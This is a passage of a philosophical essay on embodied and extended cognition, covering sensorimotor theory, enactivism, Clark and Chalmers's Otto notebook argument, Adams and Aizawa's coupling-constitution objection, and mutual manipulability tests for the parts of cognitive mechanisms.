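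It could still be an argument for constitution. When two things are coupled, you can't predict what either will do from its own equation alone, so it makes sense to treat them as a single system. The philosopher Anthony Chemero says the same of an animal and its environment. A child's brain and fingers are at least loosely coupled in this sense, since the brain moves the fingers and the state of the fingers affects what the brain does next.

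Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa call the step from being coupled to a cognitive process to being part of it a fallacy. Another standard example of coupled equations helps show why. The number of foxes depends on the number of rabbits, and vice versa, so the two form a single ecological system, but the rabbits are not part of the foxes. Similarly, the brain and hand might form a single system in which only the brain thinks. The equations also leave open what the parts are made of. An electronic device that obeyed the first equation could replace the brass arms, and the engine would run as before. So even if the coupling argument works, it shows that the hand's role matters, not that only a hand of flesh could fill it.

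### Perceiving by moving

In 2001, the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed a sensorimotor theory of perception. It holds that people see by exploring the world, rather than by building a picture of it in their heads, and that they rely on a practical grasp of how their sensations change as they move. O'Regan and Noë call these patterns of change sensorimotor contingencies.

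The mug and the egg cup from the computationalist's example show why movement might matter. Both images cover 0.15 radians, because the egg cup is half as wide as the mug and half as far away. The person is 60 centimetres from the mug. If they lean 10 centimetres closer, the mug's image grows by a fifth, to 0.18 radians, but the egg cup's grows by half, to 0.225. The images match only while the person keeps still. The psychologist J. J. Gibson had earlier argued that moving animals get all the information they need in this way, without filling gaps by inference. A computationalist can reply that the brain still has to work out the distance from the rate of growth, which looks like another calculation.

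The sensorimotor theory holds that perceptual experience depends on sensorimotor contingencies, so it predicts that people who learn an entirely new set of them should have a new kind of experience. Newen and Gallagher describe a test with the feelSpace belt, which has a compass and 30 small motors around the waist. Only the motor that points north vibrates, so the vibration moves around the waist as the wearer turns. After seven weeks, eight out of nine wearers reported a new sense of space. Some said it was more like seeing things at a distance than like feeling something on the skin. In a later study, people who had worn the belt for six weeks learned the layout of a virtual environment more accurately than people who had not.

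Nine people is a small group, and anyone who has worn a special belt for seven weeks may well expect to notice something. But older research on blindness points in the same direction. In the late 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a device that turned camera images into patterns of touch. After some hours of practice, users could recognise the shape of a table and the chairs around it, but only if they controlled the camera. O'Regan and Noë's theory explains this well, because someone who doesn't control the camera can't learn how its images change with their own movements.

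Newen and Gallagher conclude that the belt extends the mind, because brain processes alone could not provide the new sense. This goes beyond the evidence. Brain processes alone could not provide sight in a dark room either, but that doesn't make the lamp part of anyone's mind. A brain-bound theorist can say that the new experience arises because the wearer's brain has learned how the vibrations depend on turning. The same theorist can explain why the user has to control the camera, since a brain that issues the commands can predict the resulting changes. Dreams are also awkward for the theory, because someone who dreams of running is not exploring anything. Its defenders could reply that dreamers draw on skills they learned while awake, but then the skill matters more than the movement, and the skill could well be stored in the brain.

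### Mind as a way of staying alive

The enactive view, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* in 1991, starts from biology. A bacterium is always falling apart and rebuilding itself, and to survive, it must take in some things from its surroundings and avoid others. So things can be good or bad for a bacterium, but not for a stone. Sugar is food for the bacterium only because of how the bacterium keeps itself alive. When it swims towards sugar, it is responding to what the sugar means for its survival. Enactivists call this "sense-making" and regard it as the simplest form of cognition. They see human thought as a much richer version of the same activity, carried out by the whole living body in its surroundings.

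Regulation alone is not enough for this. Weinberger notes that bodies regulate themselves much as a governor regulates an engine. Temperature and blood pressure rise and fall to meet changing demands for energy. But a governor does not have to keep itself in existence. It stays intact when the engine stops, whereas a bacterium that stops regulating itself dies.

Unlike the argument from coupling, this one gives a reason to care whether a body is alive. A device could send a brain all the right signals without keeping itself alive, so it might not fully replace a living body. Thompson and Diego Cosmelli have argued that a vat able to sustain a normal brain would have to be a kind of body.

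The argument is weakest where it moves from staying alive to thinking. Enactivists accept that there is no sharp line between mental processes and other biological ones, but many people will feel that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is not thinking. And even if minds first evolved to regulate bodies, it doesn't follow that this regulation is part of every thought a person has now. For example, the liver helps keep a mathematician alive while she works on a proof, but that hardly makes it part of her reasoning.

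Radical enactivists base their argument on representation rather than on life. Hutto, Kirchhoff and Myin (2014), in *Extensive enactivism*, argue that defenders of the brain-bound view need a principled way to say which processes are cognitive. The best candidate is that cognitive processes have content, meaning that they represent the world as being a certain way. If basic perceiving and acting have no content, this reason for locating them in the brain disappears. Hutto and colleagues conclude that basic minds involve the world from the beginning, rather than starting inside and sometimes spreading outwards.

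If their premise is true, it removes an important argument for the brain-bound view, but it doesn't show that the body is part of the mind. Without content, both sides need a new account of what makes a process cognitive, and a brain-bound theorist could still look for one based on something special about brains.

### Thinking about what isn't there

Many of the best examples for the embodied side, such as walking, are not obviously examples of thinking. Another comes from Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz, who found a single equation for how people wag both index fingers at once. At low speeds, people can move their fingers like windscreen wipers or as mirror images. If they start with the wiper pattern and speed up, their fingers suddenly switch to the mirror pattern. The equation predicts the switch and the erratic movement just before it. This is a real achievement, but Shapiro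 doubts that wagging one's fingers is cognition, except perhaps in a very weak sense.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks faced the same doubt. An earlier robot, Shakey, used camera images to build a model of a room and then planned its route. Some of its tasks took days. Brooks connected the sensors of a robot called Allen directly to three simple behaviours: avoiding obstacles, wandering, and heading for a target. These behaviours competed, and Allen got around without a model of the room. Brooks's slogan was that a robot can "use the world as its own model".

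That works only when the relevant part of the world is there. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call some tasks "representation-hungry", such as imagining a unicorn or working out how a tree would fall if sawn through at a certain angle. There is no unicorn to use as a model, and the tree has not yet fallen. Mohan Matthen imagines an animal that knows the way from A to B and from A to C, and uses this to take a shortcut from B to C for the first time. The animal seems to need some internal record of how the three places are related.

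Some embodied theorists reply by applying their methods to harder tasks. Esther Thelen and colleagues modelled a mistake that babies make. After finding a toy several times in one place, babies watch someone hide it in another but still reach for the first. Thelen's team explained this by how looking, reaching and remembering affect one another over time, rather than by a faulty idea of where objects go. Randall Beer has done similar work with a simulated agent that evolved to sort objects into categories. These tasks are closer to thinking than finger-wagging is, but they are still far from thinking about things that don't exist, such as unicorns.

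Radical enactivists concede that some human thought may have content, but say this content comes from language and other shared practices. On this view, mathematics is a skill that people learn by doing things together, such as counting aloud and on their fingers. That may be a good account of how children learn arithmetic, but it is less helpful in explaining how an adult adds five to seven silently, without using fingers or a pencil. Something has to keep track of the count, and the obvious candidate is the brain.

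The most effective reply is to give up the claim that embodiment replaces representation (replacement) and keep the claim that the body can be part of cognition (constitution). Newen and Gallagher point out that almost all embodied, extended and enactive accounts are compatible with representations of some kind. Someone who thinks that fingers are part of a child's adding can still say that three raised fingers represent the number three. They can also accept that imagining a unicorn happens entirely in the brain, because the embodied view claims only that parts of the body belong to *some* cognitive processes.

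Enactivists can't limit their claim so easily, because it is about what minds are in general. They could say that a person who lies motionless and imagines a unicorn is still breathing, digesting and keeping warm. But they would have to explain why these activities are part of the imagining, when they seem at most to keep the person alive while it happens.

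## The case that the mind extends into tools and surroundings

A child who runs out of fingers can make pencil marks instead. If three raised fingers can be part of the child's adding because of the job they do, it is hard to see why three marks on paper can't be. Clark and Chalmers made the best-known case for extending the mind beyond the body in this way in 1998, and listed their names in order of how strongly they believed the thesis.

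Clark and Chalmers's "The Extended Mind" defends two claims: that some cognitive processes run partly outside the body, and that some of a person's beliefs are partly outside it. The claim about beliefs is much bolder, and several of the objections apply only to it.

### Turning shapes on a screen

In the computer game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall from the top of the screen, and the player turns each one and moves it sideways to fit it into the pile at the bottom. To find out whether a shape will fit, the player can imagine it turned, or press a key to turn it on the screen and look.

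Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, estimated how long it takes to rotate a shape on the screen and in the head. A quarter turn on the screen takes as little as 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the key. They put a quarter turn in the head at 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, based on a pilot test in which three players looked at pairs of shapes and pressed a button to show whether the two matched or were mirror images. That estimate is probably too high, because the times on their graph, which run from 600 to 1,300 milliseconds, include taking in both shapes and pressing the button. Since the times rose steadily with the angle between the shapes, the turning itself probably took no more than about 350 milliseconds per quarter turn, which is close to the time on the screen.

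How players used the key is better evidence. A shape with four possible orientations needs one and a half turns on average to reach the right one, but players turned such shapes more than that. Sometimes they turned a shape within 100 milliseconds of its appearance, before it was fully in view. They were more likely to do this when neither the visible part nor its column on the screen identified the shape. In those cases, an early turn revealed the shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh also found that as players improved, they later undid a larger proportion of their moves.

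Kirsh and Maglio call these moves epistemic actions, physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking easier, quicker or more reliable. An embedded theorist can accept this and say the player's hands help the brain.

Clark and Chalmers therefore needed another argument, so they compared three players. The first turns the shapes in imagination. The second can press the key that makes the computer turn them. The third, in an imagined future, has a brain implant that turns the shapes by the same computation as the computer. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the third player's thinking. But the computer does the same work for the second player, and the only obvious difference is that it does so outside the player's head.

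The general rule behind this comparison is the parity principle. Under this principle, if part of the world does something that we would readily count as part of a cognitive process "were it done in the head", then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

The principle rules out treating the skull as important in its own right, but it leaves open what makes a process cognitive, so even two of the thesis's firmest critics can accept it. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, agree that being inside the brain can't be what makes something cognitive, but they object to the example. When a player imagines a shape turning, the brain represents the shape, whereas the shape on the screen is the block itself and doesn't represent one. The key also changes how electrons strike the screen, which is nothing like what a brain does. They think Clark and Chalmers said too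 little about how the implant works. If it works like imagination, it differs from the key, and otherwise, if it works as the key does, it wouldn't clearly count as thinking.

### Multiplying on paper

Wilson uses the example of multiplying on paper, which requires no imaginary implant, and calls such a computation wide because some of its states lie outside the person. Adams and Aizawa argue for the opposite conclusion using 347 × 957, an example that clearly shows which steps happen in the person and which happen on paper.

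| Step | In the brain | On the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Set out the sum | Guides the hand | 347 above 957, with units, tens and hundreds in columns |
| 7 × 7 | Recalls 49 | A 9 in the answer row and a small 4 above the tens |
| 7 × 4 | Recalls 28, reads the 4, gets 32 | A 2 in the answer row and a small 3 above the hundreds |
| 7 × 3 | Recalls 21, reads the 3, gets 24 | The finished row, 2,429 |
| Multiply by the 5 and the 9 | Repeats the same routine | Two more rows, 17,350 and 312,300 |
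| Add the rows | Reads and adds one column at a time | The answer, 332,079 |

The brain does all the recalling and adding, but most of the storage is on paper. In Wilson's view, people who work this way may keep in their heads only pointers to places on the page. A description of the computation that left out the page would have gaps. For example, it would not explain why 28 becomes 32, which depends on a 4 written above the tens column.

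A critic might object that this is only a way of describing what happens, just as astronomers can model the planets with a computer program that the planets don't run. Wilson replies that whatever standard separates real computing from a mere model applies equally inside and outside the head. On Wilson's account, a system can run a program if its physical states change in step with the program's states, and it does run the program if it interacts in the right way with whatever stores the program. A brain working with a sheet of paper can meet that standard if a brain alone can.

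Another objection is that the most successful computational theories are about processes such as early vision, which work in isolation from most of what a person knows. Wilson points out that a process can be isolated from the rest of the mind and still depend on information in the surroundings.

Wilson's argument shows that *thinking* extends onto the page only if the multiplication counts as thinking because of the computation it carries out. Adams and Aizawa can accept every line of the table and still say that the page lets a brain with limited memory rely on eyesight instead.

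### Otto's notebook

Someone could accept that processes extend into the world and still hold that beliefs, desires and experiences are all in the head. Clark and Chalmers allow that this may be true of experiences. For belief, they give the example of two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything useful in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too.

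Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, as opposed to an occurrent one, which the person is currently thinking about. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto had the same standing belief before he opened his notebook, because the entry did for him what the stored memory did for her. They also imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook puts the museum on 51st Street. If they are right, the twins have different beliefs even though their bodies are identical.

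The most common reply is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the museum's location when he looks it up. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, calls this the "Otto 2-step". Nobody explains Inga's trip by saying that she believed the address was in her memory and then consulted it. Clark thinks that Otto uses his notebook just as unreflectively, so a belief about the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of his trip.

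Clark and Chalmers did not think that every written record is a belief. They listed four features of Otto's case:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers weren't sure the fourth condition was necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing. None of the other conditions has to hold perfectly. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark or take it into the shower, but Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep or very drunk. They also imagine Lucy, whose memory is unusually poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She retrieves the address less efficiently than Inga does, but she still has the same belief about it.

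### Words and thoughts

Adams and Aizawa see a deeper difference between Otto and Inga. The marks "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook mean something only because people have agreed to use them that way, so their content is derived. A thought about 53rd Street doesn't get its meaning from any agreement. Adams and Aizawa argue that cognition must involve this non-derived content, which the notebook lacks.

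Clark doubts that the distinction is clear, but accepts it for the sake of argument and gives a counterexample. People can solve a problem by imagining overlapping circles that stand for groups. The overlap stands for shared members only by convention, yet the image is clearly part of their thinking. So at least some parts of a cognitive process can have derived content. Adams and Aizawa had already said they were unsure how much of a process had to have non-derived content, and *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* repeats that a cognitive state need not consist entirely of it.

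Clark concludes that nothing is left to answer. He seems right about processes, because plenty of non-derived content is active in Otto's brain while he reads, and a requirement on the process as a whole doesn't exclude the page. He seems less right about beliefs. When Otto is asleep and the notebook is shut, the entry has only derived content, yet it is supposed to make it true that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street.

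Clark admits this is a harder question, and responds by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed text in their brains and read them when necessary. He thinks we would certainly count the pictures as part of the Martians' memory. Perhaps we would, but Adams and Aizawa could say that a Martian doesn't believe what a picture says until the Martian has read it.

### Whether a notebook is a kind of memory

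Adams and Aizawa also argue that sciences group things by their underlying causes. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon listed hot things to find out what heat was. His list included sunlight, damp hay, horse dung, and vinegar that stings the skin. These turned out to have no common cause, and no single science explains them all. Adams and Aizawa expect the same of a category that includes brains, notebooks and photograph albums. They accept that thinking could have extended beyond the body, as digestion does in spiders that inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the result, but they believe it doesn't.

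Memory is their best example. People who hear a long list of words tend to remember the first few (the primacy effect) and the last few (the recency effect) better than those in the middle. They also remember more if they can group items into meaningful chunks. Otto's notebook shows none of these effects, since the middle of a written list is as legible as the ends.

In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert argues that findings about human memory fit external records badly. For example, people following a conversation have to keep track of what everyone has said, and someone who did this by writing it all down and leafing back through the pages would ruin the conversation. An explanation of conversation therefore has to treat internal memory and external records differently. A defender of extended cognition could define memory broadly enough to include both, but Rupert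 doubts that this "generic memory" would explain anything.

Clark replies that things with different mechanisms can still belong together at a higher level of description. Brains and computers are physically very different, but Adams and Aizawa don't regard that as a reason to reject computational theories of mind. Otto and Inga might suitably be described in terms of storing, transforming and retrieving information. Clark also suspects that the brain's own mechanisms are varied. The processes that produce conscious sight, for example, may work quite differently from those that use vision to guide a reaching hand. If cognitive processes had to share a mechanism, some of what happens in the brain might not count as cognitive either.

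Much of the case that Otto's notebook is part of his mind depends on this coarse description of memory as whatever stores information and supplies it when the person needs it. The claim that the notebook matches Inga's memory, the reply that an occasional failure of access doesn't matter, and Clark's hope for a science that covers both all depend on it. On a finer description, which includes what people forget and how quickly they remember, Otto and Inga are not alike.

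Lucy's case is a good reason not to make the description too detailed. If she has beliefs despite her odd memory, primacy and recency effects can hardly be essential to having them. But a coarse description that can explain why Otto walked to 53rd Street may be useless for explaining why he forgot the address. Rupert is right that psychologists mostly want to explain things like the forgetting. That doesn't show that Otto lacks the belief, because people attributed beliefs to one another long before anyone measured a recency effect.

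Clark's example of the imagined circles doesn't depend on the coarse description, because it is about meaning rather than memory. Wilson's argument doesn't depend on it either, because the 4 above the tens column only has to do what the rules of multiplication require, whether or not paper otherwise resembles human memory.

### Aids that do what brains can't

Some defenders of the extended view think it was a mistake to rely on resemblance. Paper is useful in long multiplication because it is *unlike* memory. The digits don't fade, there is room for as many as the calculation needs, and their positions keep the tens apart from the hundreds without effort. Clark has also made this argument, writing in a passage quoted in *Enacting Media* that external structures function so as to "complement our individual cognitive profiles". Supporters often call this approach the "second wave" of extended-mind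 theory, though Clark and Chalmers had already described language as a complement to inner states.

The psychologist Merlin Donald's history of external symbols gives the argument some support. As Adams and Aizawa summarise it, people began to store symbols outside their heads about 40,000 years ago, by decorating bodies and graves. Donald argues that such symbols eventually made possible kinds of thinking, such as formal proof and systematic classification, that are largely absent from cultures without them. On this view, a blackboard adds to a mathematician's memory and also lets the mathematician think in ways that no unaided brain could.

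If a tool can be part of the mind because it complements the brain, the differences between notebooks and brains are harmless. But this gives up the original reason for counting the notebook as part of the mind, which was the parity principle's comparison with something in the head that everyone counts as cognitive. Complementing a brain is not enough, because embedded theorists also think that tools let people do things they otherwise couldn't, yet they don't count the tools as part of the mind. A telescope lets an astronomer see things the naked eye can't, but few people would say that the telescope does any of the seeing.

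Defenders therefore need to explain how a tool becomes integrated with the person who uses it. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes two of their answers. Some point to the tool's causal role, which brings back the question of how finely to describe that role. Others point to how people handle the tool. They count a sheet of paper used for multiplication as part of the calculation because the person keeps writing on it and reading from it, and each step depends on the one before. This view is close to the argument from coupling, so it needs a test that separates parts of a cognitive process from things that merely influence it. Mutual manipulability is the main candidate. Experiments are needed to determine whether people treat tools as they treat their own memories and limbs.

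### How far the mind would spread

If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, other things may be too. Rupert imagines that Otto remembers how to call directory enquiries. The operator is always available and easy to reach, and Otto never doubts the numbers he hears. The first three conditions then imply that Otto already has beliefs about the phone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd.

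The fourth condition prevents this, because Otto has never consciously accepted most of those numbers. But Rupert thinks the condition considerably weakens the extended view. It would be arbitrary to require past acceptance of beliefs in notebooks but not of beliefs in brains. And conscious acceptance presumably happens inside Otto. If something becomes part of his mind only once he has consciously accepted it, it looks more like a tool that his mind uses. Clark and Chalmers could accept this special role for consciousness, since they claim only that some parts of the mind are outside. Rupert agrees that this is consistent, but thinks it leaves little reason to prefer their view to the embedded one.

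Clark's later version of the conditions leaves out past acceptance and relies on trust. A person must accept what the resource supplies more or less automatically, without the scrutiny they would give to someone else's opinion. Clark thought that Google on a phone failed this test. That may be true of web pages in general, but the test doesn't rule out phone numbers, because almost everyone trusts a directory.

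Clark has since applied the same ideas to generative AI. In an interview that Stephen Downes quoted in 2025, Clark said that outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is properly integrated with what the biological core knows, and predicted that people would get used to this with "more personalized A.I." An assistant that keeps a user's own notes and returns them on request is much like Otto's notebook. One that composes a new answer is more like the directory, because the user has never accepted that answer before, even if the user trusts it completely. Reliable access is also a condition, and according to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds with online services will be vulnerable if those services become unavailable, for example in a power cut.

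### Giving up a premise

Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, thinks that the argument about Otto is valid but that its conclusion is unacceptable, so one of the premises must be false. Gertler sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same part in explaining what he does as the standing beliefs in his brain.
2. The standing beliefs in his brain are mental states of his.
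3. Anything that plays the same explanatory part as one of a person's mental states is also one of that person's mental states.
4. So the entries are mental states of Otto's.
5. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

One objection is that minds could overlap. Suppose Otto shares the notebook with his twin brother Ingo, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. They would then literally share beliefs, and neither would have the special access to his own mind that people are supposed to have. Gertler also imagines Elsa, who has willingly given a demon control of her thoughts. The demon is always available and she can't help accepting what it makes her think, so it seems to meet the conditions for being part of her mind. Yet if she wonders whether a demon controls her, she is surely wondering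 about something outside her.

Most critics would reject premise 1, but Gertler rejects premise 2. Gertler holds that only occurrent states are mental in the full sense, and that standing beliefs are mental only because they can become occurrent or affect occurrent states. Otto's notebook and Inga's stored memory therefore have the same status, as Clark and Chalmers said, but neither is strictly part of a mind. Gertler also argues that neither is needed to explain behaviour. The notebook leads Otto to 53rd Street only by making him think, at that moment, that the museum is there. If his twin misread "51st" as "53rd", the twin would also walk to 53rd Street. This is the screening-off argument again, but it holds present thoughts fixed instead of brain activity.

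Clark and Chalmers foresaw this position and called it extreme, but conceded that it might be the most consistent way to deny that Otto has the belief. It is hard to accept because people ordinarily think that Inga's beliefs, hopes and loyalties are part of her mind even when she is thinking about lunch, while on Gertler's view they are part of it only in a derivative sense. Anyone unwilling to accept that has to reject another premise. Premise 1 is the easiest to doubt, because it is true only if a coarse description of memory is good enough.

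Gertler objects to the claim about beliefs, so the multiplication example is largely unaffected. Wilson claims only that the small 4 above the tens column is part of how the person works out the answer, which doesn't require it to be something the person believes.

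## When an influence on thinking counts as a part of it

Someone who multiplies on paper depends on the page at every step. Defenders of the extended view often count the page as part of the calculation because of this dependence, but Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think the dependence is no reason to do so.

### The coupling-constitution fallacy

Adams and Aizawa mock Clark's view by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is concluding that something is part of a thinker's mind because it is causally connected to the thinker. In their view, it makes no difference how close the connection is. If Otto's notebook is part of his memory because he always has it with him, uses it often and trusts it, then a rock that he treated the same way would be part of his memory too.

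Their other examples come from outside psychology. The nerves that run to a muscle are coupled to it but not part of it. The nerve endings release a chemical that makes the muscle contract, but releasing the chemical is not part of contracting. A spinning bowling ball knocks down the pins partly because of how it grips the lane, but the spinning does not spread from the ball into the lane.

These examples show that a causal connection to a process is not enough to make something part of it. It also matters which process we mean. The lane is part of bowling a strike, though not of the ball's spinning. So to decide whether the fingers are part of a child's adding, we need to know whether adding is more like bowling a strike or the ball's spinning.

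The joke about the pencil is less effective, because no single neuron in the mathematician's brain thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet everyone counts the neurons as parts of the system that thinks. Supporters of the extended view need to claim only that the pencil is also part of such a system.

Clark rejected the accusation in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006). Adams (Zed, not Fred) and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. But they think the accusation raises the good question of when cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system. They answer that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its activity means. Aizawa, in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited* (2012), accepts that most people now recognise the simplest coupling arguments as fallacious, but maintains that such arguments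 are still more common than supporters realise.

The better arguments for counting an influence as part of thinking rely on loops, in which two things affect each other. Sunshine may improve a person's mood, but the mood has no effect on the sun, whereas in finger counting the influence runs both ways. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* (Mckilliam, 2024) describes a similar loop in a car, where the exhaust drives a turbocharger, which forces more air into the engine and so increases its power. Cars can run without turbochargers, but in a car that has one, the turbocharger seems to be part of what turns the wheels. It would be odd to class it with the starter motor, which has no further effect once the engine is running, or with the rev counter, which has no effect on the engine.

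The philosopher John Haugeland tried to settle which loops matter by proposing that a system divides into parts where the connections are few and simple. Tens of millions of nerve pathways link the brain to the muscles and senses, so he concluded that no natural line divides the brain from the body. *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (Kaplan, 2012) gives several reasons to doubt this. In one experiment, signals from only 20 to 60 neurons were enough to produce natural reaching movements in a prosthetic arm, so perhaps the connection does not need to be so rich. A strong connection also does not make one thing part of another. For example, a toaster stops working when the current does, but the generator at the power station is not part of the toaster.

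### A test for parts

Kaplan thinks the same problem arises outside the study of minds. A gecko can climb a wall because millions of tiny hairs on its feet are attracted to the surface. The attraction is negligible beyond atomic distances, so it depends on the wall as well as the hairs, which gives some reason to say that the mechanism of sticking extends beyond the gecko's skin. Biologists need a general way to find the parts of a mechanism, and Kaplan proposes using the same method for thinking.

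The method is mutual manipulability, which the philosopher Carl Craver developed from the way neuroscientists work. To find out whether the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is part of the machinery of spatial memory, researchers recorded its activity while rats ran through familiar mazes. They also suppressed it and checked whether the rats could still find their way. The hippocampus became active when the rats ran the mazes, and the rats did worse when it was suppressed, so the researchers inferred that it was part of the machinery.

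Kaplan states the two conditions in symbols. The whole activity is ψ, the candidate part is φ, and f stands for "some value that depends on":

- **M1:** when an ideal intervention sets φ to φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- **M2:** when an ideal intervention sets ψ to ψ₁, φ takes the value f(ψ₁).

M1 requires that changing the candidate changes the whole activity, and M2 requires that changing or starting the whole activity changes the candidate. An intervention on one of them is ideal if it affects the other only through that change. Putting mittens on a child who is adding would not be ideal, because mittens might also be distracting. Secretly folding down one finger would be closer to ideal. If the child then stops at thirteen instead of twelve, the fingers satisfy M1. If asking the child to add makes the fingers go up, they also satisfy M2. Paper meets both conditions just as easily, since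 altering the small 4 above the tens column changes the answer, and starting to multiply puts marks on the page.

Kaplan claims that anything that meets both conditions is a part, but not that every part meets them. The following examples come from Kaplan and Mckilliam.

| Candidate | Whole activity | Does changing the candidate change the activity? | Does starting the activity change the candidate? | Do people usually count it as a part? |
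|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | A rat finding its way | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gravity | Reaching for a target | Yes | No | No |
| Extra blood flow to a busy brain area | Doing a mental task | No | Yes | No |
| Fatty sheath around a nerve fibre | Carrying a nerve signal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Oxygen in a room | A candle burning | Yes | Yes | No |

The test sensibly excludes gravity and increases in blood flow. People's reaching movements changed when researchers roughly halved or doubled the usual force of gravity, but reaching does not change gravity. Extra blood reaches a brain area slightly after the neurons there become active, so preventing only this delayed increase should not affect the task.

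Kaplan can accept the sheath as an exception, because the test isn't meant to find every part. The candle is a more serious problem. Burning uses up oxygen and a lack of oxygen weakens the flame, so the test counts the oxygen in the room as part of the flame's activity, though people usually regard it as only a condition for burning. Craver's original version avoids this result by also requiring the candidate to lie within the whole activity in space and time. But to apply that requirement, we must already know whether the fingers lie within the adding, so the test can't settle that question.

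One of Kaplan's examples is a theory of reaching in which the brain sets the muscles so that their springiness pulls the arm to rest at the target, without planning the arm's whole path. If the theory is right, the stiffness of the muscles should pass the test, because changing it would change the path, and starting to reach engages the muscles. A brain-bound theorist could agree that muscles are part of the machinery for reaching but deny that this part of reaching is thinking. Kaplan therefore turns to a task that requires memory.

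### Copying a pattern of blocks

In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) describe an experiment in which people used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. One area of the screen showed the pattern, another held a supply of blocks, and a third was a workspace for the copy. The researchers asked people to work as quickly as possible but did not tell them how.

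People can easily remember two blocks at a time, so they could have copied eight blocks with four looks at the model. Instead, they sometimes looked at it as many as 18 times. They often looked twice for a single block, in this order:

1. They looked at the model, apparently to find out the colour of the next block.
2. They looked at the supply and picked up a block of that colour.
3. They looked at the model again, apparently to find out where the block went.
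4. They looked at the workspace and put the block down.

People seemed to collect each piece of information just before they needed it, instead of remembering it. Pelz suggests in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task* that they were balancing the effort of looking again against the effort of remembering more of the pattern, and that looking again usually took less.

Starting the task produced a characteristic pattern of eye movements, as M2 requires. To test M1, the researchers had people do the same task while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen. They could still copy the block pattern, but it took them about three times as long. According to Kaplan, further experiments ruled out the explanation that they were slower just because they saw the blocks less clearly. Kaplan concludes that supporters of the extended view have an objective basis for saying that eye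 movements are part of the mechanism behind this task.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the slowdown. First, people naturally look at what they are working on, so keeping their eyes still takes effort. If that effort slowed them down, the intervention was not ideal. Second, Kaplan applies a stricter standard elsewhere. Stopping a person's lungs would stop them recognising objects, but Kaplan denies that the lungs are part of object recognition, because making them work harder would not affect it. Fixing the gaze only took eye movements away, so by that standard someone should also test whether *adding* them changes how people copy blocks.

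Even without these doubts, an embedded theorist can explain the result by saying that the brain uses the eyes to fetch information at the right moment and works more slowly when it can't. Keeping the eyes still and moving the picture to match the brain's commands to them would not settle the matter, because an embedded theorist and someone who thinks that only the role matters would both expect normal performance. They would expect the same if simulated signals replaced a finger or a whole limb.

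### The objection that no experiment could show it

Suppose a teacher wants to find out whether raising the class's average mark would cause individual pupils' marks to rise. No experiment could test this, because the teacher can't raise the average without directly changing somebody's mark. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, argue that M2 requires something equally impossible:

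1. A whole activity can't change unless at least one of its parts changes.
2. The whole does not cause the change in its part, because a cause and its effect must be separate things.
3. So whatever changes the whole must also change some part directly, not by way of the whole.
4. But an ideal intervention on the whole would have to change the part only by way of the whole.
5. So nobody can carry out an ideal intervention of this kind, and no real part can satisfy M2.

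Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" when it affects something by more than the intended route, like a thick finger that presses two keys at once. If eye movements are part of copying blocks, then asking someone to start copying is fat-handed, because it starts the copying and the eye movements together. If the eye movements are only a cause or an effect of the copying, the intervention could be ideal. The same argument applies to neurons, so it doesn't favour the brain-bound view. Taken strictly, mutual manipulability implies that thinking has no parts, even in the brain.

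One response is to relax the test. The philosopher James Woodward, who developed the idea of an ideal intervention, now allows an intervention on a whole to directly change the things that make it up. Neurons can pass this version of the test. But whether the eye movements pass depends on whether they are among the things that make up the copying, which is what the test was meant to find out. Someone who thinks copying takes place in the brain will say that fixing the gaze affected the eye movements, which then affected the copying from outside.

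The relaxed test also makes the results ambiguous. If one switch controls both a lamp and a fan, they always go on together, but the lamp is not part of the fan. Similarly, the instruction to copy the blocks might set off both a mental process and eye movements that merely accompany it. Baumgartner and Wilutzky argue that any results that fit the claim that one thing is part of another also fit the rival claim that both are effects of the same causes.

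Experiments can still show that something is not part of a cognitive process. If researchers changed the copying and the eye movements independently, they would show that the eye movements were not part of the copying. But repeated failure to separate them would not prove that they are inseparable, and even if they were, the rival account would still fit the data. Ruling out one candidate would also be weak evidence against the extended view, which claims only that some cognitive process has a part outside the brain.

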